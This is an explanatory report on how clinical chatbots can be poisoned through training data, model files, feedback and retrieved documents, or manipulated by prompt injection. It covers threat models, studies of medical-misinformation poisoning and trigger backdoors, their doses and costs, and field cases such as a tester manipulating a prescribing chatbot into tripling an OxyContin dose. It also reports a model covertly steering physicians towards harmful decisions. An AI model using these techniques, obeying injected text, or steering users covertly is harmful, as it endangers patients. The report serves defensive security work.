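# Data poisoning and prompt manipulation of clinical chatbots: attack paths, safeguards and monitoring

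## How a clinical chatbot is built and where false information can enter

A clinical chatbot uses a large language model (software that has learned to produce text from very large collections of writing) to give medical information or advice to patients or clinicians. Its answers depend on text from people who publish on the web, the developer's staff, the hospital that operates it, the publishers of its reference documents and the patient who asks the question. Anyone who can add to that text can in principle change the answers. An attacker may do so through data poisoning, which means deliberately placing false or malicious examples in the data the model learns from, or through prompt injection, which means supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions while it is in use.

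Many patients use these systems through general consumer products. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, by the company's own count, and that US users have been able to connect their medical records to it since July 2026. Outside data also point to heavy use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found that one in ten of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in US panel was mainly about health, more than any other subject. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose and that a quarter use them to work out what is causing their symptoms.

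Clinicians have their own products, such as OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions with citations to the literature. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. US clinicians sent it 270 million queries in that time, 51.9% of them about clinical decisions. The study did not test whether the answers were right. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, as the medical-AI site Iamedicale noted in *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary.

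Hospitals have also started putting chatbots in their patient portals. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut introduced PatientGPT in March 2026. It reads the patient's record, explains laboratory results and flags possible drug interactions, and its pilot had produced nearly 400 conversations by May, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). HealthTech (2026) reported that by August, Hartford was on track to invite more than a million adults to try it by the end of the year.

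A hypothetical hospital runs a medication chatbot for its patients. Its developers downloaded an openly available language model and trained it further on 20,000 conversations written by another model. The chatbot looks up information in a library of drug leaflets and answers 10,000 questions a day, such as whether someone on a blood thinner may take ibuprofen.

### The parts, and whose text enters at each

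Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes huge collections of general text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The text comes from anyone who publishes online, including medical journals and health agencies but also forum users and people selling supplements. Nobody vets all of it. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that having medical experts screen all the text would be impractical and prohibitively expensive.

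Few medical developers carry out this stage, because it takes too much computing power and data. Most, as Goh and colleagues describe, fine-tune an open model, write careful prompts for an existing one or add a document search, and privacy rules often push health care organisations towards models they can run locally. The invented hospital's chatbot therefore contains whatever its base model learned from material written by strangers. The hospital also has to trust everyone who handled the model file before the download, because anyone with a copy of an open model can edit its parameters directly and publish the altered version. Security researchers call this attack model poisoning.

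Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a specialised dataset. The developer picks the text, which might be clinical notes, examination questions or conversations between patients and doctors. The dataset is far smaller than the pretraining collection, so each example makes up a larger share of what the model learns at this stage.

Learning from human feedback usually comes next. People compare or grade the model's answers, and another round of training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. The feedback is mostly scores or choices between two replies, and sometimes corrected answers. It may come from paid raters, clinicians or ordinary users.

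Users' conversations can also become training data. OpenAI excludes conversations that draw on connected medical records from training, but whether it trains on other health conversations depends on the user's settings. A well-known example of the risk of learning from the public is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself in real time from its exchanges on Twitter. Users poisoned it, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours of its launch in 2016, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025).

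After training, the model's parameters normally stay fixed, and new text reaches it only as input. Before each answer, the surrounding software combines text from several sources into one long input. This begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that staff at the hospital or its supplier write and that users usually do not see. These instructions influence the model's answers but do not fully control them. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) describes an assistant that takes patients through a back-pain questionnaire under a system prompt that tells it to give no therapy recommendations. Its developers also expected that the model might add explanations that were not in the original questionnaire, so they included wording that a doctor had advised on.

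In retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The content the model receives depends on the publishers of those documents and, equally, on whoever decides what goes into the collection. MedCity News (2026) reported that OpenEvidence has content partnerships with JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine. In the invented hospital, drug manufacturers write the leaflets and a member of staff uploads them.

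A patient's record can enter in the same way. Pennic (2026) reports in *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* that a second PatientGPT, at Atlantic Health in New Jersey, draws on medication lists, chronic conditions and medical history. Many people write in a patient's record, some of them at other institutions, and Goh and colleagues point out that imported notes or outside documents could contain malicious instructions.

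Stored memory carries notes from earlier conversations into later ones. These notes record what the user said, usually condensed by the model, so a false statement saved in March can still affect an answer in June. OpenAI lets ChatGPT form memories from health conversations but not directly from connected records. Goh and colleagues advise operators to keep each patient's session memory separate to prevent leaks of private information. Separation also keeps one patient's false statements out of another patient's answers.

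Connected tools let a chatbot fetch information from other software or take actions in it. In October 2026 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, launched a feature that lets its AI assistants read from and perform tasks in other companies' apps (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Anyone who can write in a connected app can therefore add text that the chatbot may read. Tools also increase the possible damage, because a manipulated chatbot with permission to edit records could change a medication list as well as give bad advice about it. Goh and colleagues therefore want a clinician to approve such changes first.

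### Synthetic data

The invented hospital's 20,000 conversations are synthetic data, meaning training text generated by a model rather than recorded from people. Medical developers have practical reasons to use it. Real clinical data often require an ethics board's approval, data-sharing agreements and compliance with privacy law, and removing identifying details takes more time and money. Even then, the records may have gaps and entry errors, as *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* explains.

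Privacy alone can be reason enough to use generated text in place of patient records. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* aimed to produce a model for Spanish-language health records that could be published without any risk of leaking patient data. The study gave a language model only short phrases that the same researchers had already published and checked for identifying details, and the language model wrote new clinical sentences around them.

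In other cases, little data exists. *Democratizing cost-effective, agentic artificial intelligence to multilingual medical summarization through knowledge distillation* reports that researchers found no accessible, trustworthy collection of medical conversations exclusively in Arabic, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 4,000.

The basic way to build a clinical chatbot is to collect questions or case descriptions, have one model answer them, clean up the answers and train a second model on the result. *MedChat*, a chatbot that takes a patient's history without an internet connection, was built this way. Its developers started with 10,080 samples from three public datasets. Each sample linked a set of symptoms to a disease, and none came from a real consultation. A large "teacher" model turned the samples into dialogues with follow-up questions and clarifications. The developers then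 removed filler and redundant replies, standardized the format and fine-tuned a much smaller "student" model on the dialogues. In other projects, a model plays both sides of the conversation. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* used models as both patient and coach, and acknowledged that invented questions may miss some of the complexity and variety of real ones.

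Synthetic data help protect patients' privacy but are harder to trust. If the teacher model gets a drug interaction wrong, it may repeat the error in hundreds of fluent dialogues, and the student model will learn it as if it came from many separate consultations. An attacker could get the same effect by tampering with the teacher model, the questions or the finished file. People usually check only part of the data. In the Arabic project, a medical student reviewed about 20% of the conversations, which left roughly 3,200 without that check. For the invented hospital, one person reading all 20,000 conversations at two minutes each would need 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks.

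### Poisoning, prompt injection and ordinary mistakes

The hospital's chatbot might tell a patient on the blood thinner warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Data poisoning could be the cause, but there are usually more ordinary causes to consider.

The model may simply have made an error, as chatbots can make serious ones without being attacked. When researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 clinical cases under 16 sets of conditions, it rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The study appeared in February 2026, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), and OpenAI has since introduced newer models for health questions.

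False information may also come from an outdated source. The leaflet may predate a warning, or the patient's record may be wrong. OpenAI cautions that a connected record can still list a medication after the patient has stopped taking it.

Models also invent facts, guidelines and journal articles. Accurate citations only partly protect against bad answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, found that OpenEvidence avoided fabricated references but sometimes misinterpreted real ones.

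Intent distinguishes poisoning from accidental error, and it can't be established from a single wrong answer. Evidence of intent has to come from the training files, the record of who changed them, or a pattern of errors concentrated on one drug or one kind of patient. Some poisoning teaches the chatbot a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, or trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a patient feature such as an age group. Testers who never include it will see the chatbot work normally.

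Prompt injection does not change the model's parameters. It is direct when the attacker types instructions into the chat, and indirect when the instructions are inside a document, image or web page that the model reads. In NIST's classification, data poisoning requires control over training data, while an attacker who uses prompts only needs to be able to query the system or control an outside resource that it reads.

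Poisoning and injected instructions also differ in how far the damage spreads. Poisoning alters the model itself, so the fault affects every hospital that installs it and persists until someone retrains or replaces the model. An injected instruction typed by one patient ordinarily affects only that patient's conversation. An instruction hidden in a drug leaflet can affect every conversation that retrieves the leaflet, but only in the hospital whose library holds it, and deleting the file removes the cause. Investigators can confuse the two kinds of attack, because faults planted before deployment may look like attacks on the running system, as Goh and colleagues warn.

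A forged leaflet that only states a wrong dose fits neither definition neatly, because it gives the model no instructions and the model never trained on it. The chatbot will still repeat the wrong dose for as long as the leaflet stays in the library.

### Measuring an attack and a check

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Suppose the invented chatbot has a backdoor, and on one day its trigger appears in 25 of the 10,000 questions. The chatbot gives the attacker's answer to 20 of those 25. If each question with the trigger counts as an attempt, the attack success rate is 20/25, or 80%, even though only 0.2% of the day's answers are harmful.

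Suppose also that those 20 are the only harmful answers that day, and that the hospital automatically checks each answer against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as linked pairs, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check raises 100 alarms, 15 of them for harmful answers. Recall is the share of harmful answers that a check catches, here 15/20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 15/100, or 15%. The check wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the 9,980 harmless answers, but 85 of the 100 alarms the pharmacist has to review are false, and five patients receive harmful advice that raises no alarm.

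## Listing the attack paths and judging how realistic each is

A threat model is a written list of the ways someone might attack a system. For a clinical chatbot, each entry should name the attacker, the motive, the access needed, the point where false text enters, the intended harm and how long the attack would likely go undiscovered.

One entry for the invented hospital might describe a marketing manager at a drug company who wants to sell more of the company's painkiller. The company writes the drug's leaflet, so the manager already has the necessary access. The false text enters through the leaflet library, and the chatbot starts to play down the bleeding risk for patients on warfarin. The hospital finds out months later, when a pharmacist happens to compare the new leaflet with the old one. An entry such as "hackers corrupt the AI" would be too vague to show which safeguard would stop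 the attack.

According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who poisons a model has to choose which training examples to alter, what cue will trigger the behaviour, what the model should then do, and whether to give the victim poisoned data or a finished poisoned model. Someone who supplies only data has to leave the training to the victim. Fendley and colleagues point out that many researchers who test data poisoning assume they know how the victim will train the model. A real attacker often won't know this, so laboratory success rates may overstate what an outsider could achieve.

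### Who would do it, and with what access

Money is a likely motive, and there is a precedent from before clinical chatbots. Practice Fusion, which supplied free record-keeping software to doctors' offices, admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. For nearly $1 million, it built an alert meant to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the drug company's marketing department helped design it. The scheme required no break-in because the vendor put the alert in its own software. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reported that the alert went off about 230 million times between 2016 and spring 2019. The public learned of the scheme in January 2020, three to four years after the alert first appeared.

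Companies have already tried cheaper ways to influence chatbots. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts to plant entries in the memory of people's AI assistants. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses and some of them in health. Clicking a company's "Summarize with AI" button sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft did not report any patient receiving worse advice as a result. Still, both cases suggest that a threat model should include not only a dangerous dose but also a preference for one product, which would be harder to notice.

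In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) focus on insiders whose jobs already let them add data, such as records staff, data analysts and research coordinators. These insiders cannot access the model's code or the computers that train it. They might want to harm a particular group of patients, sabotage an institution, damage a competitor or benefit personally.

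Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), an annual analysis of data breaches, attributes 81% of 1,438 confirmed health care breaches to outsiders and 19% to insiders, including staff who made mistakes. The motive was financial in 99% of the breaches, and 32% involved a third party such as a supplier. These figures describe stolen or exposed data, so they cannot establish who would poison a chatbot. But an outsider with a stolen password has the same access as the employee it belongs to, and the hospital should plan for both outsiders and insiders.

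### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight attack scenarios for health care AI, none of which describes a real incident. They prioritized studies that reported reproducible attacks with measured results, so experiments in which poisoning failed were less likely to be included. The experiments were done under laboratory conditions, and many used general text or image datasets.

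The team also rated its confidence in each scenario. A high rating requires direct support from studies relevant to health care. Medium means similar studies in related fields support the scenario, and low means the team extrapolated with significant uncertainty. Five scenarios are rated medium, three low and none high.

Three of the eight could affect a clinical chatbot. The other five have little to do with chatbots. Of these five, the three rated medium concern an X-ray system that misses pneumonia in certain groups, an operating-room scheduler and a pathology model that several hospitals train together. The two rated low concern organ allocation and the rationing of intensive care in a crisis.

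**Poisoned clinician feedback (medium).** A hospital adapts a model to its own practice with 1,000 to 5,000 clinical examples that include feedback on the model's answers. An insider with access to the feedback system adds 100 to 200 biased examples, or 2% to 20% of the total. The model learns to recommend particular drugs when a subtle cue appears in a patient's description. The recommendations remain clinically plausible, so colleagues may mistake them for ordinary differences between doctors. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the attack would take 6 to 12 months to discover. The medium rating seems fair because poisoned feedback succeeded in 60% to 75% of attempts in the controlled experiments they cite, but the researchers made up the feedback and did not work with a hospital's live system.

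**Scripted fake patients (low).** An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to book appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months. Each gives a scripted history, such as unusual heart symptoms that the "patient" plays down. An AI scribe, software that turns a consultation into a written note, accurately records what they say. When the health system later trains its clinical AI on these notes, the model learns to underrate those symptoms.

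Abtahi and colleagues put the payments at $100 to $400 per person, or $20,000 to $200,000 in all, and name insurers, drug companies, competitors and ideological groups as possible organisers. They acknowledge that there is no precedent. They estimate that the plan would go undiscovered for more than a year, or forever, partly because privacy rules make it harder to compare visits across patients. The plan looks weaker than its price suggests, because hundreds of recruits would have to keep quiet for more than a year, and the effort would be wasted if the health system never trained a model on its notes.

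**A compromised model supplier (medium).** A foreign state, a competitor or a rogue employee adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned examples to the data a supplier uses to pretrain a medical model. The supplier sells the model to hospitals, and the resulting backdoor survives each hospital's fine-tuning. Abtahi and colleagues project that the attack would affect 50 to 200 institutions at once and take more than a year to discover, since no single hospital would see the whole pattern.

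The case for a supply-chain attack draws on the breach of the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders altered a product before it went out to thousands of organisations. The breach shows that attackers can reach customers through a supplier. The evidence on whether a backdoor in a medical model would survive so many different rounds of fine-tuning comes from laboratory work.

### How long an attack would last

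The delays in these scenarios are expert estimates, not measurements of how long it took to discover poison planted in a working clinical system. Abtahi and colleagues state this clearly in the journal article, but their earlier preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), described the range of 6 to 12 months or longer as "observed". The journal article isn't fully consistent either. In it, they assume that discovery takes 12 to 24 months when they project harm, but then conclude that detection often takes "12-24+ months".

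The number of harmful answers patients receive depends heavily on this guess. The backdoor in the earlier example produced 20 a day. If the hospital found it after two weeks, patients would have received 280, compared with about 3,600 after six months and 7,300 after a year. Practice Fusion's three to four years is a real duration, but it comes from one case, in which the supplier was hiding its own conduct.

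### What the incident databases contain

Searches of two public databases, the OECD's AI incident monitor and the AI Incident Database, found no confirmed case of anyone maliciously poisoning a clinical chatbot.

The entries that come closest describe accidents, experiments and marketing. The OECD's *AI Chatbots in Healthcare Cause Privacy Breaches and Risky Medical Advice* (2026) covers exposed medical data and a mix of right and wrong advice. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail, Enabling Spread of Health Disinformation* (2025) covers a study in which researchers got leading chatbots to produce convincing false health information. In the AI Incident Database, Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) describes a prompt injection experiment with virtual patients.

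The OECD monitor's entry on Microsoft's discovery, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), puts the number of companies at more than 50, but Microsoft counted 31 companies and about 50 prompts. AI writes the monitor's summaries, so anyone who uses an entry as evidence should check the original report.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because both databases draw on news articles and journalists cannot report a poisoning that nobody has noticed. That attacks are hard to detect is also no reason to assume that hidden ones are common.

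### Grading the paths

In the table below, "shown in the field" means that someone, whether an attacker or a researcher, made the path work on a product in public use. "Shown in the laboratory" means that it worked on a model or in a setting that researchers set up for the test. "Argued for" means that the case for it rests on reasoning from other attacks.

Manipulation through the user's message is the attack path with the clearest field evidence from a medical product. The security firm Mindgard tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, a company whose AI also renews certain prescriptions in a Utah pilot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported that the chatbot tripled an OxyContin dose and spread false claims about vaccines after testers fed it fake regulatory updates. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News that this happened within a single session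 and did not change how the system worked for anyone else. He also said the company's programs exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, whatever appears in a conversation. The two accounts are compatible, because the chatbot was easy to manipulate but the effects stayed within the testers' session.

The field evidence for attacks through retrieved documents comes from hoaxes. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a web page of invented claims about hot-dog-eating reporters and found leading chatbots repeating them less than 24 hours later. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly looked the page up, because 24 hours is too short for a new round of training. In a medical hoax, researchers in Gothenburg invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread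 False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot accepted it as real. This case is harder to classify, because the chatbots could have learned about the disease in training or found it through a search.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that poisoned web text can corrupt a medical model through training. The researchers put false medical information into a copy of a popular training dataset. An attacker needs only a place to publish, not access to the model, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* explains. Some people are already trying to poison models this way. Futurism also reported on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to feed corrupted text to AI companies' web crawlers, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants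 to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing protest movement in August 2026. Neither article establishes that the campaigns have damaged a model.

Researchers have demonstrated two other paths. PoisonGPT, released in 2023, was an altered model disguised as a legitimate open one, and it spread specific false claims (Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023)). In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to steer physicians towards harmful decisions, and only two of the 225 physicians suspected systematic steering.

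| Path | Access an attacker needs | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | A place to publish online | Shown in the laboratory | Alber and colleagues; bixonimania may be a field case |
| Synthetic data: a tampered file | The teacher model, its questions or the finished conversations | Shown in the laboratory | Tests of poisoned fine-tuning text, collected by Abtahi and colleagues |
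| Synthetic data: an AI scribe's notes on fake patients | Several hundred recruits | Argued for | Scenario by Abtahi and colleagues |
| Feedback | An account that can rate or correct answers | Shown in the laboratory | Experiments with invented feedback; Microsoft's Tay is a non-medical field case |
| Altered model files | A site for sharing models, or access to a supplier | Shown in the laboratory | PoisonGPT; the supplier scenario is only argued for |
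| System prompt | Editing rights at the hospital or its supplier | Shown in the laboratory | Barrit and colleagues |
| User message | The chat window, or a link that the user clicks | Shown in the field | Mindgard's test of Doctronic |
| Retrieved document | A web page that the chatbot searches, or upload rights to its library | Shown in the field, on the open web | The hot-dog page |

### Where the invented hospital should start

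The user's message and the retrieved document would rank highest on grades alone. The hospital also has to consider how many patients each path could reach and how much it would cost to close.

The leaflet library deserves protection first. The hospital's chatbot does not search the open web, so an attacker would need a manufacturer's cooperation or the login of the employee who uploads the files. That makes an attack less likely than the hoaxes suggest, but if the chatbot used the ibuprofen leaflet to answer 300 of its 10,000 daily questions, a false statement in it could affect 9,000 answers in a month. A second person could approve each new leaflet in a few minutes.

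Tampering with the system prompt ranks alongside the previous attack path. The evidence comes from an experiment, but a single edit would affect all 10,000 answers a day. Few people need editing rights, and the hospital can record every change at almost no cost.

Before release, the hospital should check the downloaded model and the 20,000 synthetic conversations. It can confirm fairly quickly that the model file came from its real publisher. The conversations will take longer, because someone has to establish who handled them and review their content.

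User messages also need testing before launch, since anyone can send one. They rank lower because the damage usually stays within one conversation. They would rank higher if the chatbot could edit medication lists or request prescriptions, or if it kept memories between conversations.

The hospital can do little about poisoned web text that its base model was trained on years ago, apart from testing the finished chatbot. Attacks through false feedback or fake patients can wait, because this chatbot does not train on ratings or visit notes. If the hospital later decides to train on either, it should revise this list of attack paths before adding any of that data.

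## Checking web text and medical literature used for training

The developer of the invented hospital's base model could have checked the web text before training on it, which the hospital could not. That check needs to be more thorough if a small amount of false text can do harm. The most direct medical evidence on how much it takes comes from a poisoning experiment by Alber and colleagues at New York University, who used The Pile, a public collection of training text.

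### The experiment on The Pile

The team first sorted The Pile's 22 parts by how easily an outsider could slip false text into them if someone collected them again today. It labelled 15 parts "stable", mostly because people moderate or vet them, including Wikipedia and PubMed's journal articles and abstracts. The seven "vulnerable" parts include GitHub, YouTube subtitles and Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The labels describe resistance to tampering, not accuracy. Project Gutenberg counts as stable because nobody can corrupt a book published before 1919, even if its medical advice is wrong.

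The researchers then picked 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They appear in The Pile more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents, according to TechSpot. Most mentions of medical concepts are in the PubMed parts, but a significant share are in Common Crawl. Amplyfi, a market-intelligence company, puts the share in all the vulnerable parts combined at 27.4%.

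For half of the topics in each field, the team had GPT-3.5 write false articles that looked like research papers. The other topics served as controls. Futurism reported that GPT-3.5 produced 150,000 false articles within 24 hours.

The first seven models had 1.3 billion parameters each and trained on 31.4 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One model received only the original text. For the other six, false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of all the training text. TechSpot describes these as shares of the text on the attacked field, which would be a much smaller amount. The 50,000 false articles on one field averaged 600 tokens each, or 30 million in total. Since 0.5% of the training text is 157 million tokens, the model must have processed each false article about five times.

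For the lowest dose, the team used misinformation about vaccines and a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens.

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model a few opening words, such as a drug's name followed by "risks", and let it continue. Human reviewers then read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether they could hurt a patient. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had produced a passage. The prompts were neutral, so the models produced harmful text without anyone trying to provoke it, although *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls the prompts adversarial.

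At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, the poisoned models produced harmful passages more often on the attacked topics. According to TechSpot, they also did so on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered.

The smallest share of poisoned training tokens that had a significant effect was 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Harmful content rose by 4.8% at this level, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism. This almost certainly means percentage points, because a few hundred passages are too few to detect a relative rise that small. TechSpot reported that more than 7% of the answers at this level contained incorrect information. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

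The result at 0.001% is fairly fragile. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives its P value as 0.038. If the poison had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100, just inside the conventional limit of 5. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. The finding is strong enough to take seriously, but it does not establish 0.001% as a threshold.

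Alber and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow the best evidence, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts and fine-tuned one model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harm. The first two failures are not very surprising, because the models had never learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents. A chatbot trained to do both might respond better.

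### What the false articles cost

Generating 50,000 articles cost Alber and colleagues less than $100. To poison 0.001% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, an attacker needs one million false tokens, or about 1,700 articles of 600 tokens each. The team's paper gives a figure of 2,000 somewhat shorter articles, at a cost of $5. For LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the team calculated that the same share would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100, but they did not carry out that attack. A summary from NYU Langone, the team's own institution, suggests that the researchers corrupted GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but they trained all the poisoned models themselves.

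These prices cover only writing the articles. The attacker still has to get them into someone's training data, a step the researchers skipped by inserting the articles directly.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of poisoning training data through comments on other people's web pages. Of the pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for one large open dataset. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. At that rate, planting 2,000 texts would take about 1.5 million attempts. Automated posting makes this possible, but it would take much more work than the $5 figure implies, and the simulated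 comments were far shorter than Alber's articles. An attacker who publishes on their own site would face different odds.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that poisoning attacks need not get harder as training collections grow, because attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

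The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced nonsense. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, the latter about a sixth of the lowest dose in the vaccine experiment. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data, and the researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models.

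The likely reason is that every poisoned document the model trains on strengthens the link between the trigger and the gibberish. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding even a billion more of them does little to weaken the link. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. However, Souly and colleagues found that a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

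In fine-tuning, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones made a fixed amount of poison more effective.

### Why a false medical belief is different

The figure of 250 documents applies to planting a made-up trigger phrase, which no accurate document contradicts, and not to changing a medical belief. An attacker trying to teach a model that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, for example, has to counteract thousands of accurate documents, each of which pushes the model back towards the right answer.

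In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched open training collections for documents about 12 disputed medical claims. They found that the share of documents supporting a claim predicted a model's false answers better than the number of supporting documents did. In Dolma, one of these collections, they estimated that 46,000 documents support a link between vaccines and autism, or 31% of the documents that took a clear position on it. Only about 5,000 supported the claim that fluoride causes cancer, but they made up 61% of those that took a clear position, and none of the three tested models with open training data denied the claim. These estimates are rough because GPT-4o classified no more than 100 documents per claim.

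Experiments with planted facts also show diminishing returns from adding more documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters came to believe 8% of false facts after training on one document about each, 28% after 100 documents and 32% after 500. But the change in any single belief may be sudden. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued a model's pretraining on false statements and saw beliefs flip between one saved version and the next, in one condition after only about 100,000 tokens. A developer who finds no effect from a small amount of poisoned text therefore can't assume that slightly more would be harmless.

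A backdoor that produces gibberish is also a poor stand-in for medical misinformation because gibberish is easy to notice. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the same pattern holds for more harmful behaviours or larger models. Souly and colleagues showed that a large volume of clean text does not protect a model from a rare trigger. Alber's result is more relevant to false medical beliefs, even though the effect was smaller and the statistical evidence weaker.

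### Do the results apply to current models?

The largest model in these two experiments had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are many times larger. The Pile also predates much of the text and many of the filters that developers use now. The biggest uncertainty is whether the effects of poisoning survive the extensive training after pretraining that is meant to make a commercial chatbot helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test this for their backdoors.

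Graf and colleagues tested a milder kind of manipulation, poisoning the pretraining text so that models would favour one product over a rival, such as Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's. At a dose of 0.001%, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary training on chat and safety examples, the gap fell to 2.3 points. At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect survived this training in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, compared with less than 15% in the two largest.

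This is encouraging, but it conflicts with Alber's finding that fine-tuning failed to remove the poison. The two studies used different training data and measured different things, so they don't settle how much influence a false medical claim would retain in a modern chatbot. Large AI laboratories could answer the question by poisoning their own models in private and publishing the results.

Anthropic argues that knowing that 250 documents are enough for an attack helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main obstacle has always been getting text into the training data at all. Developers can also inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has acted, which gives them an advantage if they actually carry out those checks.

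### Checks a developer can run

Reading a random sample won't work. If one document in 100,000 is false, someone who reads 10,000 documents has about a 10% chance of seeing one. A 95% chance would require reading 300,000 documents, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Searching by topic improves the odds considerably. If all the false articles dealt with Alber's 60 topics, and the search were limited to the 4.5% of documents that mention them, about one in 4,500 of those documents would be false.

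**Source lists.** The simplest check is to record where every document came from and grade each source by who can write in it, as Alber's team did. The grades show which sources to inspect first, but they don't show which pages within a source are most vulnerable. Vandalism on a little-read Wikipedia page may go unnoticed, and an attacker can time an edit so that it is on the page when someone copies the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

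**Curated subsets.** A developer could go further and take medical text only from journals and other vetted collections. Jia and colleagues found that the documents supporting disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from peer-reviewed research. Excluding the commercial sites and blogs would remove a lot of bad advice.

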